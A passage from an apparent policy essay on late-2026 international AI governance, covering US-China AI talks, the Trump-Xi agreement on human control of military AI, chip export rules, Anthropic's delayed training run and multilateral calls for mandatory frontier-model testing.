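The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides would compare ways of testing models before release and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). These plans are closer to Daley's bargain than to a cap, although they do not include its monitoring.

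President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. China's state news agency, Xinhua, was vaguer, reporting only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

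Trump's position moved within days. At the summit he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. That rule would restrict where chips may be, but it would gather them in one country without limiting the size of each site.

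American policy on chips is closer to what Dodge and Hochberg recommend. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China, including on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions broke understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures, The Straits Times reported. An economist told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump may find it harder to keep any promise to Xi because the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November.

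AI companies have themselves called for a slower pace. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he also wants federal law to require risk assessments before each new training run, along with independent tests and outside experts working inside each company. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities. The delay and OpenAI's proposed limits apply to models rather than computing sites. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, but only to make them harder to steal.

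Other governments want more than voluntary measures. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December to build support for a larger one in May 2027 (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*). Trump and Xi were also due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida.
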